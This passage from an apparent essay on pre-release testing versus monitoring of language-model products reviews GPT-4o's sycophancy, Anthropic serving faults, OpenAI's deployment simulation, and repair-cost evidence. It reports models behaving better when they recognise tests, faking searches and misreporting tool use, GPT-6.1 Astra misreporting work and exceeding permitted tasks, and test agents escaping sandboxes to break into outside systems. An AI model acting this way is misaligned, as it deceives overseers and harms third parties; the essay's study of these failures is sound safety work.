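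Only EchoLeak's attack path is specific to language models, because it needed a model to treat an outsider's text as instructions. Leaving Ollama servers open is also an ordinary error, though an intruder can do more with a model that can call tools.

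## Flaws that tests missed and operation revealed

Customers discovered that Copilot was processing confidential emails, an error Microsoft could have tested for. The best evidence against relying on tests alone comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have published detailed accounts of faults that their tests missed and that appeared only when the public used the product.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

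In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, sycophantic, meaning that the model tried to please users even when this was bad for them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Its safety evaluations covered malicious users and high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide. Experts on how the model should behave also spent time talking to it. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing ratings, preferences and usage.

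The automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk and were researching related problems. Some experts felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

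The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and then judged it partly by the same ratings. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do better in both training and the test. An A/B test, like a staged release, is monitoring on a small scale, and here it also missed the fault.

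OpenAI had tested the changes in the update separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday, usage data and feedback had made the problem clear. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours. OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions.

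Testers could have exposed the support assistant's fault earlier with pairs of prompts. One prompt might ask neutrally whether a policy covers a flooded cellar. The other would ask the same question but add that the policyholder is certain it does and is furious about the delay. If the policy excludes floods, the assistant should say so equally often in both cases. A few hundred answers would be enough to detect a large difference.

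### Faults in Anthropic's servers

A model can also give worse answers even when its weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software and settings used to run its Claude models in August and September 2025.

The first flaw sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer prompts, which made the answers worse. It began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of that model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests made it much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of the model's requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated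 trouble while others had none.

On 25 August a configuration error on one type of server occasionally assigned a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who wrote in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer.

The third fault had been dormant. To choose the next token, the servers first found the most probable candidates. Some calculations used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, which are more precise. In the 16-bit format, 0.4012 and 0.4008 both round to about 0.4004, so two parts of the program could rank different tokens as the most probable, and the best token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had added a workaround for one form of this problem in December 2024. In August it corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a separate fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the top candidates.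 That method sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on how many requests the server processed together and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic normally checked changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and manual spot checks, and released them to a small group first. It says these evaluations missed the decline users noticed, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, Claude may still reach the right final answer after producing a wrong token in the middle of a calculation.

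The evaluations were also too noisy to reveal the flaw. Suppose the model normally answers 80% of a benchmark's 500 questions correctly, and four of the questions (0.8%) go to the wrong server. Even if the model gets all four wrong, its expected score falls by only about 0.6 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of 1.8 points. If the evaluation runs on correctly configured servers, the score does not fall.

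Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not tell their reports apart from the usual variation in feedback and did not start investigating until late in the month. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's routine change.

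Anthropic deployed a repair for the routing fault on 4 September. On 12 September it wrote in *Model output quality* (2025), a series of public notices, that it had deployed a mitigation for each problem, but the routing repair was not complete on all platforms until 18 September. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and added a test for unexpected characters. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

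### Claude Code in 2026

Better evaluations did not prevent another series of complaints. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces these complaints to three changes in March and April 2026. In one, Anthropic deliberately reduced how much the model reasoned by default, then reversed the change after users objected. The other two had unintended effects.

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can see why it made each change to a program. On 26 March Anthropic introduced an update that was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but the software deleted it again on every later turn. The model continued working but became forgetful and repetitive.

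This fault passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments, one of them running only inside the company, made it harder to reproduce. A deliberate test could still have exposed it by leaving a session idle for an hour, sending several messages, and checking whether the reasoning from earlier turns was still there. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7, which was not yet public when the fault went live, found the error when it also had the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

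On 16 April Anthropic added a system prompt instruction limiting the length of the model's messages. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. After complaints, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop. A test needs nearly 3,000 independent answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 77% correct, so a small test could easily miss it.

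Some prompt changes have much larger effects. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, added general rules to the user's prompt for a small open model that had to answer from supplied documents and cite them. The model then passed 9 of 30 cases, down from 26. Thirty cases were enough to detect the drop because the effect was large and the test covered the task that the rules disrupted.

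InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, of 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. She found that the model had started editing sooner instead of investigating the problem first. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her audit, but the symptoms she reported fit the causes Anthropic found. Her method differed from routine monitoring because she compared behaviour across thousands of sessions instead of judging one at a time.

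The table shows how long each unintended fault lasted, counting to the start of its repair or withdrawal.

| Fault | Went live | Repair or withdrawal began | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | 28 April 2025 | 4 |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 |
| Unexpected characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 |
| Wrong candidates for the next token | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 9 or 10 |
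| Deleted reasoning in Claude Code | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
| Length limits in Claude Code | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

The routing fault lasted longest, but for most of that time it affected few requests. All six flaws were common or obvious enough for the public to notice within weeks. Users would not complain about a faster response from a shared cache, or about a stranger's telephone number that they mistake for a hotline.

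### Tests that differ from real use

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and several of Anthropic's faults arose only in the live serving system. Even a test that covers every behaviour and runs on the live system can mislead if its prompts differ from those of real users or if the model detects that it is being tested.

Developers often test models with difficult prompts because these are more likely to provoke a failure. But the failure rate on such prompts may rise while the rate in real use falls. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give an example from OpenAI, where they work. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe answers to difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. In ordinary ChatGPT use, the rate of such answers fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies.

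A model may behave better when it infers that it is being tested. If it behaves well in every test it recognises, more of those tests will never reveal the fault. The rule of three then gives an upper bound only on the failure rate in recognised tests.

Williams and colleagues measured how well GPT-5.2 recognizes tests by showing complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. It labeled 98.9–100% of the transcripts from each kind of conventional test as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real use. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The real-use transcripts it mistook for tests mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

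A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it while answering, so the researchers also examined the model's written reasoning. Explicit statements that it was being evaluated appeared in 1.2–26.8% of cases in alignment tests, compared with 0.018% in real use. Reasoning about how it was being overseen or scored appeared in 62–76% of those tests, compared with 0.12% in real use. Another model judged that such thoughts affected the first model's decisions more often in the tests than in simulated conversations. This is good evidence that tests can distort behaviour, but it comes from one developer's model and relies on written reasoning that may be incomplete.

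### Simulating a release

OpenAI's researchers tried to make tests more realistic by reusing real conversations. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Take a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the live service.
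3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, and fix the instructions for the model that will judge the replies. The share of replies that show each behaviour is the forecast of its rate after release.
5. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model. Check whether the list missed anything, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecasts were.

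Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They included only users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files and API requests. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 behaviours, including hateful content, invented facts and false claims about using tools.

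The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered a new set on 20 April, after the model was public. Nobody on the team looked at the results from real use until the next day, so those results could not have influenced the revised forecasts.

The simulation would have revealed one new behaviour before GPT-5.1's release. The model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something, which the researchers call calculator hacking. They discovered this only in retrospect, by auditing simulated GPT-5.1 replies. The method can therefore find a fault missing from the developer's list, but one fairly common behaviour is weak evidence of how many others an audit would catch.

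### How good the forecasts were

Among prohibited-content behaviours whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual difficult prompts. Across all tracked behaviours with changes that large, including those the difficult prompts did not test, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

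The comparison between 92% and 54% rests on only 13 cases. The simulation got 12 right and the difficult prompts got 7 right, so the two methods differed in five cases. Three of those concerned extremist content, for which the difficult prompts produced no unsafe answers from any of the models and so predicted no change. When the researchers included smaller changes, the simulation still did better, but by a much smaller margin, with 20 of 27 cases right compared with 16 for the difficult prompts.

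A forecast should also improve on the simplest guess, which is that the new model will misbehave as often as the previous one. To compare the two for GPT-5.4, the researchers gave each forecast a score:

loss = −[K · log p + (N − K) · log(1 − p)] / N,

where p is the predicted rate, N is the number of replies sampled after release and K is the number that showed the behaviour. A lower loss means that the forecast made the actual count less surprising. The simulation did better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was no lower, so the test gave no support for the claim that it improves on the previous model's rates.

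A few common behaviours largely determined this result, because they affect the average much more than rare ones do. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
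| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

The simulation predicted the large rise in false claims about tools almost exactly, but it predicted that fabricated facts would become less common, and they became more common. These two results almost cancelled out in the average. The largest error was for calculator hacking, which occurred after release at 21 times the predicted rate. Assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

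The simulation was a better predictor than the previous model's rate in 8 of the 11 cases where a behaviour changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. It is therefore more useful when a new model behaves differently, but the developer does not know in advance which behaviours will change.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations and compared them with the originals. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any difference came from the simulated conditions. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors, and without them the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect that their software for generating replies differed from the live system's, and say they have since corrected this.

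A simulation with its own serving software would also have missed Anthropic's routing fault. Replies that use tools are especially hard to reproduce, because a search or a command may return something different the second time. In a separate experiment on coding, the researchers had a model imitate the tools' responses, giving it access to the original conversation, the program's files and examples of past responses. Another model could not reliably distinguish the imitated responses from real ones.

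The forecast and the outcome can both be wrong even when they agree, because the same judge measured both. If the judge never detects a certain kind of paraphrased leak, both measured rates will be near zero.

Outsiders can use the method with public conversations. In a test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the forecasts differed from the real rates by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The vendor of the support assistant could do better by replaying its own clients' questions, with permission, whenever it changed the model or prompt.

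### Attacks that real conversations do not contain

If none of the sampled conversations asks the model to repeat a word forever, the simulation cannot show how the model responds to that request. It also cannot show the effect of a backdoor's trigger or the result of a precisely timed test of a shared cache if the sample doesn't include them.

A larger sample is more likely to include rare accidents. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for the bias, much as other researchers forecast failures from the worst prompts. But no sample of conversations can include a prompt that nobody has sent.

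Old attacks also predict new ones imperfectly. An attacker's logged conversation contains requests adapted to the previous model's replies. If the new model answers differently, a real attacker will change tactics, but the simulation stops after one reply. Attackers may also prefer the API, whose traffic this study excluded. In the US hijacking evaluation described earlier, attacks developed for a particular model succeeded far more often than the standard ones. Replaying conversations recorded before those attacks existed would have given a falsely reassuring result.

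Difficult prompts poorly predicted how often OpenAI's models failed in everyday use, but they can still show that an attacker could make a model fail. Realistic prompts are therefore suited to estimating everyday behaviour, while deliberately unusual ones are needed to find vulnerabilities.

### Is monitoring indispensable?

Attackers can invent new methods after a test is over, so developers have to keep looking for flaws after release. Zhang and colleagues argue that the main barrier to trustworthy use is the lack of threat monitoring, rather than the models' capability. They reason that all substantial software has defects and that language models have some unavoidable ways of failing. Attackers can exploit these flaws through documents, tools and the user interface. Because models behave unpredictably, formal proofs cannot give the guarantees they can for some conventional software. Operators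 should therefore expect attacks and prepare to detect and investigate them, as companies already do for their computers.

Testing is not enough, as the argument shows, but monitoring may not find the remaining faults either, because they may produce no signal. Zhang and colleagues partly answer this objection by listing 14 kinds of threat and the evidence an operator should collect for each. The table compares some of their proposals with cases where the evidence would not appear.

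| Fault | Evidence to monitor | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text | Many similar prompts, or unusually confident answers | One innocent question brings out a private detail |
| Shared cache | A cache hit by someone other than the owner of the entry | A gateway sends all its customers' requests under one account |
| Missing permission check | A retrieved document that the user may not read | Someone has given the document the wrong owner |
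| Lost refusals | Repeated rewordings of requests the model refused | The model complies with the first request |
| Backdoor | An invalid signature or changed hash on the model file | The publisher signed a model that already had the backdoor |
| Sycophancy | Higher satisfaction together with more policy violations | The operator does not measure flattery as a violation |

Lost refusals can be hard to detect in operation. A monitor that looks for people rewording refused requests works only while the model refuses. Once fine-tuning has removed the refusals, people get an answer the first time and have no reason to try again, so the monitor may raise fewer alarms as the model becomes less safe. Zhang and colleagues do not cover backdoors planted in training because they exclude attacks at that stage.

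General measures of quality help even less. Bajaj cites Pandey's study of seven ways deployed agents fail, in which no standard metric detected more than two. Some leaks also cannot be detected from a single transcript, so a better monitor will not help without more information.

False alarms limit monitoring as well. Suppose 10 of a million conversations are attacks, and a monitor catches 9 of them but also flags 1% of normal conversations. It will raise about 10,000 alarms, and only about one in 1,100 will be real. An operator can reduce false alarms by requiring several suspicious signs in the same conversation, but the monitor may then miss attacks that show only one.

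Some of the best proposals amount to systematic tests on a live system. Zhang and colleagues suggest regularly planting canaries in one tenant's data and searching other tenants' answers for them. Anthropic similarly plans to run evaluations continuously on the servers that handle customers' requests, using questions with known answers.

Ordinary monitoring is still necessary for faults that begin after release and for failures that users recognise but developers did not think to test. If the vendor of the support assistant changes its servers on a Friday, last month's test results cannot show whether clients get good answers on Saturday. Complaints may reveal a problem like this within days, as they did with GPT-4o, but they will not reveal that a well-written answer to a client's question about compensation came from the insurer's private notes.

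## The case for testing early

A vendor that cannot count on complaints to reveal a leak has a reason to look for one before any client uses the assistant. Whether the search is worth its cost depends on an argument with five premises:

1. The fault exists before release.
2. Testing finds it sooner than use would.
3. A late discovery costs more than an early one.
4. The developer fixes what testers find.
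5. Testing costs less than the harm it averts.

If a premise is false for one fault, the argument fails for that fault, even if it holds for others in the same product.

### Faults present on release day

Memorised text, backdoors and lost refusals are in the weights before the first client uses the model. Other faults develop or worsen after release. The support assistant's index may be sound on release day and leak a month later because someone filed the insurer's notes under the carrier's name. Anthropic's routing fault became serious only after a routine change to live servers. Even when an attack that extracts memorised text is new, the vulnerability it exploits was already in the weights.

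The usual reply is to treat every change as a release and to test again after each new model file, system prompt or server setting. This preserves the case for testing early, but the vendor has to pay for testing many times.

Research on conventional software gives some idea of which faults testing misses. *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?* (Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared 7,128 defects that surfaced after release with an equal number that developers had caught earlier, all from open-source C/C++ and Java projects. The defects that escaped tended to be in older code. When one escaped and one caught C/C++ defect were picked at random, the escaped one was in the older function about four times out of five. The size and complexity of the code mattered much less. The researchers suggest that old code comes to depend on assumptions nobody has written into the tests, so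 a later change can pass every test and still break something. Part of the age difference may arise simply because code takes time to reach users, who then need time to find and report bugs.

The same collection weakly supports the claim that testing finds faults sooner. The researchers sorted defects into those found before release and those found after, and about 96% were in the first group before they made the groups equal in size. But they discarded ambiguous reports and took any mention of a failed test as a sign of early discovery, although developers also test released software. The collection also leaves out faults that nobody has found.

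Testing a language model before release has the clearest advantage when ordinary use rarely triggers the fault or users cannot recognise it. People used ChatGPT for perhaps a billion hours without recognising that some of its output was memorised text. But users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, after OpenAI's tests had missed it.

### Where the hundredfold figure came from

Software engineers often estimate that fixing a defect late costs 10 to 100 times as much as fixing it early. IfSQ's *Catching defects during testing is 10 times more expensive* gives a factor of 10 for coding errors found in system testing and 10 to 25 for those found after release. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) reports that the software engineers Boehm and Basili put the factor at about 100 for problems found after delivery, but about 5 for small, non-critical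 systems.

The reasoning behind such figures is sensible. If the support assistant's designers decide early that documents need no owner, other engineers build the index, the import software and the administrators' screens on that decision. The designers could reverse it in a minute while it was still on paper, but after release engineers would have to change all three and label thousands of documents with their owners.

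The evidence that problems become harder to fix the later they are found is much weaker than the reasoning. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced the claim to a 1976 article by Boehm and found that nearly every later citation led back to his 1981 book or related work. The book drew on large 1970s systems at companies such as IBM and Bell Labs. They found only nine sources based on real project data, and in most cases nobody could check the original numbers. One later paper listed nine "studies" of the effect, but four were fictitious examples, one was a pen-and-paper exercise, and only one used actual project data.

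Another popular version, attributed to the IBM Systems Sciences Institute, puts the cost at 1 unit during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. *Rubric*, an online note on the figures, traces them to course notes from 1981 and identifies the institute as a training programme for IBM's employees. Any project data behind the ratios would be at least that old. Laurent Bossavit, who wrote a book about unsupported claims in software engineering, also criticised Boehm's curve. According to TechWell (2013), he found that Boehm had misrepresented the few studies he cited, one of which found a ratio of two to one in the opposite direction.

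### What happened in 171 projects

The claim could still be true despite its poor sourcing, so Menzies and colleagues tested it on 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had logged their working time in minutes and recorded the phases in which they introduced and removed each defect. For each review or test, the researchers divided the time spent by the number of defects removed. The table shows the median time per defect for some combinations of introduction and removal phases.

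| Defect introduced during | Removed early | Minutes | Removed later | Minutes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Requirements review | 8 | Unit test | 24 | 3.0 |
| Requirements | Requirements review | 13 | System test | 24 | 1.8 |
| Design | Design review | 11 | System test | 13 | 1.2 |
| Coding | Code review | 10 | System test | 13 | 1.3 |

Only the threefold rise for planning defects was statistically significant. The researchers also checked the slow cases, because the medians could have missed a few defects that took very long to fix, and the largest rise there was again threefold. They concluded that the effect is not a general law, though it may still occur in some kinds of project, such as very large systems.

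This evidence has several limits. Every project followed the Team Software Process, a method built around frequent reviews, which may itself keep late fixes easy. Two of the four researchers worked for the institute that developed the method. About a quarter of the defects were in documentation. The most important limit is that the records stop before delivery, so they contain no defects found by customers. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies reported increases of 40 to 100 times even before delivery, and that they found no such increase in their own data. This is a fair answer to the older studies, but it doesn't show how much effort a repair takes once customers have the software.

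In Cotroneo and colleagues' post-release data, the median time to close a report in C/C++ was 14 days for defects caught early and 25 days for those that escaped. In Java, the medians were 14 and 28 days. The number of people involved hardly differed. These are calendar days, which don't measure repair effort, since a report can sit open for a month and then take an hour to fix. The two groups also contain different defects. A fault obscure enough to escape the tests may be hard to repair whenever somebody finds it, so the data do not prove that late discovery caused the longer times. Isolating the effect of delay would require comparing similar faults found early and late.

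Computer Things' *I ****ing hate Science* (2021), a newsletter article by a programmer who went through this literature, cautiously concludes that some bugs cost far more than others, and that the expensive ones tend to be design mistakes that developers could have caught before writing code. The writer admits to not having vetted all the papers behind this view.

A two- or threefold increase in repair cost is therefore plausible, but a hundredfold one has little support as a general rule. This dispute matters little for a security fault, because it concerns only the labour of repair. When an assistant discloses a policyholder's medical claim, the largest losses are usually the injury to her, compensation and lost customers. There is even less evidence about the size of these losses. *On the costs and profit of software defect prediction* (2019) reports no general empirical evidence on what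 defects cost after release. Some are ruinous and others cost almost nothing, so the paper recommends that each organisation estimate an average from its own past defects. A vendor would do better to estimate the damage from a particular leak than to multiply its repair bill by 100.

### What nobody can take back

With language models, there are two stronger reasons to expect serious harm from late discovery. The first is that nobody can take back disclosed data. The vendor can reverse a mistaken refund, but it can't make a stranger forget a telephone number or a competitor forget a price list, so a repair protects only the people whose details have not yet leaked.

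The second applies to developers who publish a model's weights for anyone to download. They can post a corrected version but cannot make people use it, and the faulty copies keep their memorised text or backdoor. Few of the Ollama servers described earlier ever received fixes for known flaws, which suggests that few owners would replace a faulty model.

Removing memorised text may require retraining the model, which is expensive. This is a reason to test before training ends, when the vendor can still delete duplicate text from the training data or stop training early at little cost. Once training is over, the expense is no reason to test sooner, because retraining costs the same whether a tester finds the text the day before release or a month later.

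A company that runs its language model only on its own servers can limit the harm from a fault found late, because it can replace the model for everyone at once. OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o within days. Some users may have acted on bad advice in the meantime, but the fault stopped doing new damage when the previous version returned. Early testing matters most when the damage can continue after the fault is fixed, as with leaked records and published weights.

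### GPT-6.1 Astra

Finding a fault helps only if the developer fixes it. OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o despite its experts' doubts. A developer may also block one exploit without fixing the vulnerability behind it.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its test results. The model was meant to carry out complex tasks with less human help, and OpenAI had planned to release it in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in OpenAI's tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the task it had permission for without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it would rely on external tools when this was unsafe.

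Ordinary use might have taken longer to reveal these faults. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Users tend to like that. Someone who asks a model to do two hours' work and receives a confident summary has little reason to suspect that it leaves something out. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described how hard it is to keep a model within its limits while letting it push through obstacles.

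The case shows that a developer will sometimes cancel a launch because of a test. How much harm this prevented is unknown, because the public never used the model and OpenAI itself reported the results.

Shelving a model also differs from repairing it. OpenAI said it would investigate what had gone wrong with GPT-6.1, and about seven weeks later it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, compares it with GPT-6 Astra, the model it replaced. GPT-6.2 did about as well on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. The comparison doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 improved on GPT-6.1, but poor reporting was one of OpenAI's reasons for shelving GPT-6.1, and GPT-6.2 was still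 worse at it than GPT-6. GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising evaluations, which makes its similar scores less reassuring.

The tests led to some repairs. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra had become easier to jailbreak, or talk out of its refusals, and adjusted how the model handles high-risk requests. thezvi thinks this solved only part of the problem. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran regression tests, repeating jailbreaks from previous rounds of testing to make sure they no longer worked.

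### A rule for deciding

A vendor can combine the premises into a rough calculation for a single fault. Let

- π be the chance that the product has the fault,
- d the chance that the test finds it if it is there,
- L the expected loss if nobody finds it before release,
- F the cost of fixing it early, and
- C the cost of the test.

Without the test, the expected cost is π·L. With it, the vendor pays C for certain. If the fault is there, it also pays F when the test finds it and loses L when the test misses it:

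expected cost with the test = C + π·[d·F + (1 − d)·L].

Subtracting this from π·L shows that the test is worth running if

π·d·(L − F) > C.

Suppose the vendor thinks there is a 20% chance that the index ignores permissions. The test would find the fault 60% of the time, the expected loss is $500,000, and an early fix costs $50,000. The test is then worth

0.2 × 0.6 × ($500,000 − $50,000) = $54,000.

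If the expected loss is only $100,000, the same test is worth $6,000. A test that costs $20,000 is a good investment in the first case and a bad one in the second. Other changes to the first case have similar effects:

| Change to the first case | Value of the test |
|---|---|
| None | $54,000 |
| Expected loss of $100,000 | $6,000 |
| A poor oracle, so the test finds the fault 10% of the time | $9,000 |
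| A 2% chance that the fault exists | $5,400 |
| The vendor fixes only half of what it finds | $27,000 |

The last row needs an extra factor, because the formula assumes that the vendor repairs every fault it finds.

L is an expected loss that accounts for the chance that no one ever triggers the fault, so a 10% chance of losing $5 million counts as $500,000. When L is smaller than F, as it is for faults too rare to matter, the vendor should leave the fault alone even if it knows about it, and looking for it wastes money. For a vulnerability, L has to include the losses an attacker could cause by exploiting it.

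ACCU's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* argues that people who promise savings from early detection tend to forget what detection costs. Finding a mistake early is sometimes more expensive than finding it late. Colleagues who won't read a requirements document may happily try out a working program, and some mistakes show up only when the parts run together. The rule answers this objection by including C, which varies enormously. A program would run the 132 direct permission checks proposed for the support assistant in minutes, once somebody had written them. A search for an unknown backdoor could take specialists weeks and still have a small d.

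A harder problem is that nobody has good figures for π. The vendor can turn the formula round and ask how likely the fault would have to be. In the first case, a $20,000 test pays for itself if π exceeds

$20,000 / (0.6 × $450,000) = 7.4%.

It is much easier to judge whether a hastily built index has more than a 7% chance of ignoring permissions than to say whether the chance is 15% or 25%.

The formula compares testing before release with never testing. If the vendor could run the same test a week after release, testing earlier would save only the expected loss from that week and any increase in the cost of the fix. That saving may be very small if the flaw is a tone of voice that annoys customers, but it could be large if anyone who asks the right question can get claims data, because a week is enough time to copy the data.

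The result also depends on whose losses count. Suppose a leak would cost the vendor $100,000 in refunds and lost business, and cost policyholders $400,000. The test is worth $54,000 to the vendor and policyholders together, but only $6,000 to the vendor, which decides whether to run it. A vendor can therefore follow the rule and still test too little, unless a contract or a court makes it pay for policyholders' losses.

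### Tests that do harm

So far C has covered only staff time and computing, but incidents in 2026 showed that testing can also harm people outside the test. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that versions of their models had got into other organisations' systems over the internet during testing. In the largest incident, OpenAI agents left a cybersecurity evaluation, compromised outside accounts and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

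A model can be more dangerous in a test than in public use, because testers measuring its capabilities may switch off the public version's protections and give it tools and a hostile task. Based on later experiments, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, though the company is judging its own safeguards. If it is right, the agents could do this damage because they were in a test.

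Training runs present the same danger. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run did not stop until about two and a half hours later. Monitoring worked here because contact with the outside world is easy to recognise. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI then paused work on its most capable models and has since resumed training them without internet access.

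The UK's AI Security Institute showed that testers can study dangerous behaviour without endangering anyone. It gave models cybersecurity tasks in a fully simulated environment and counted how often they carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives the rate as 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Some attacks continued after the models were told explicitly that anything not listed was out of bounds.

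Isolating a model during testing can make the test less realistic. The institute acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra may have acted differently because it recognised the simulation. Testers therefore have to weigh realism against safety when they build an environment, and the choice is harder with a stronger model.

In the decision rule, C should include the expected damage from the test. If a $20,000 test also has a 1% chance of causing $2 million of damage, its expected cost is $40,000, which is still below $54,000. With a 2% chance, the cost is $60,000, so the vendor should redesign the test. The vendor can easily do this for the support assistant by having the refund tool act on a copy of the database and the email tool deliver to a mailbox that the testers own.

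### What law and guidance require

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, so testing is no longer only the developer's decision. *Article 55* covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning dangers that come with the most advanced capabilities and can spread widely through the products built on them. Developers must evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and must conduct and document adversarial testing. The article sets no deadline relative to release. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* dates these duties from 2 August 2025 and lists risk mitigation and incident reporting, so developers must also attend to what happens in use.

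The model's developer has the duty to test. The vendor of the support assistant would not normally have to test anything, even though its fine-tuning may have removed refusals that the developer had checked.

The EU AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Providers will have to test these systems before putting them on the market, but the EU has postponed this requirement until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. In the United States, NIST's generative AI profile recommends testing before deployment, but following it is voluntary.

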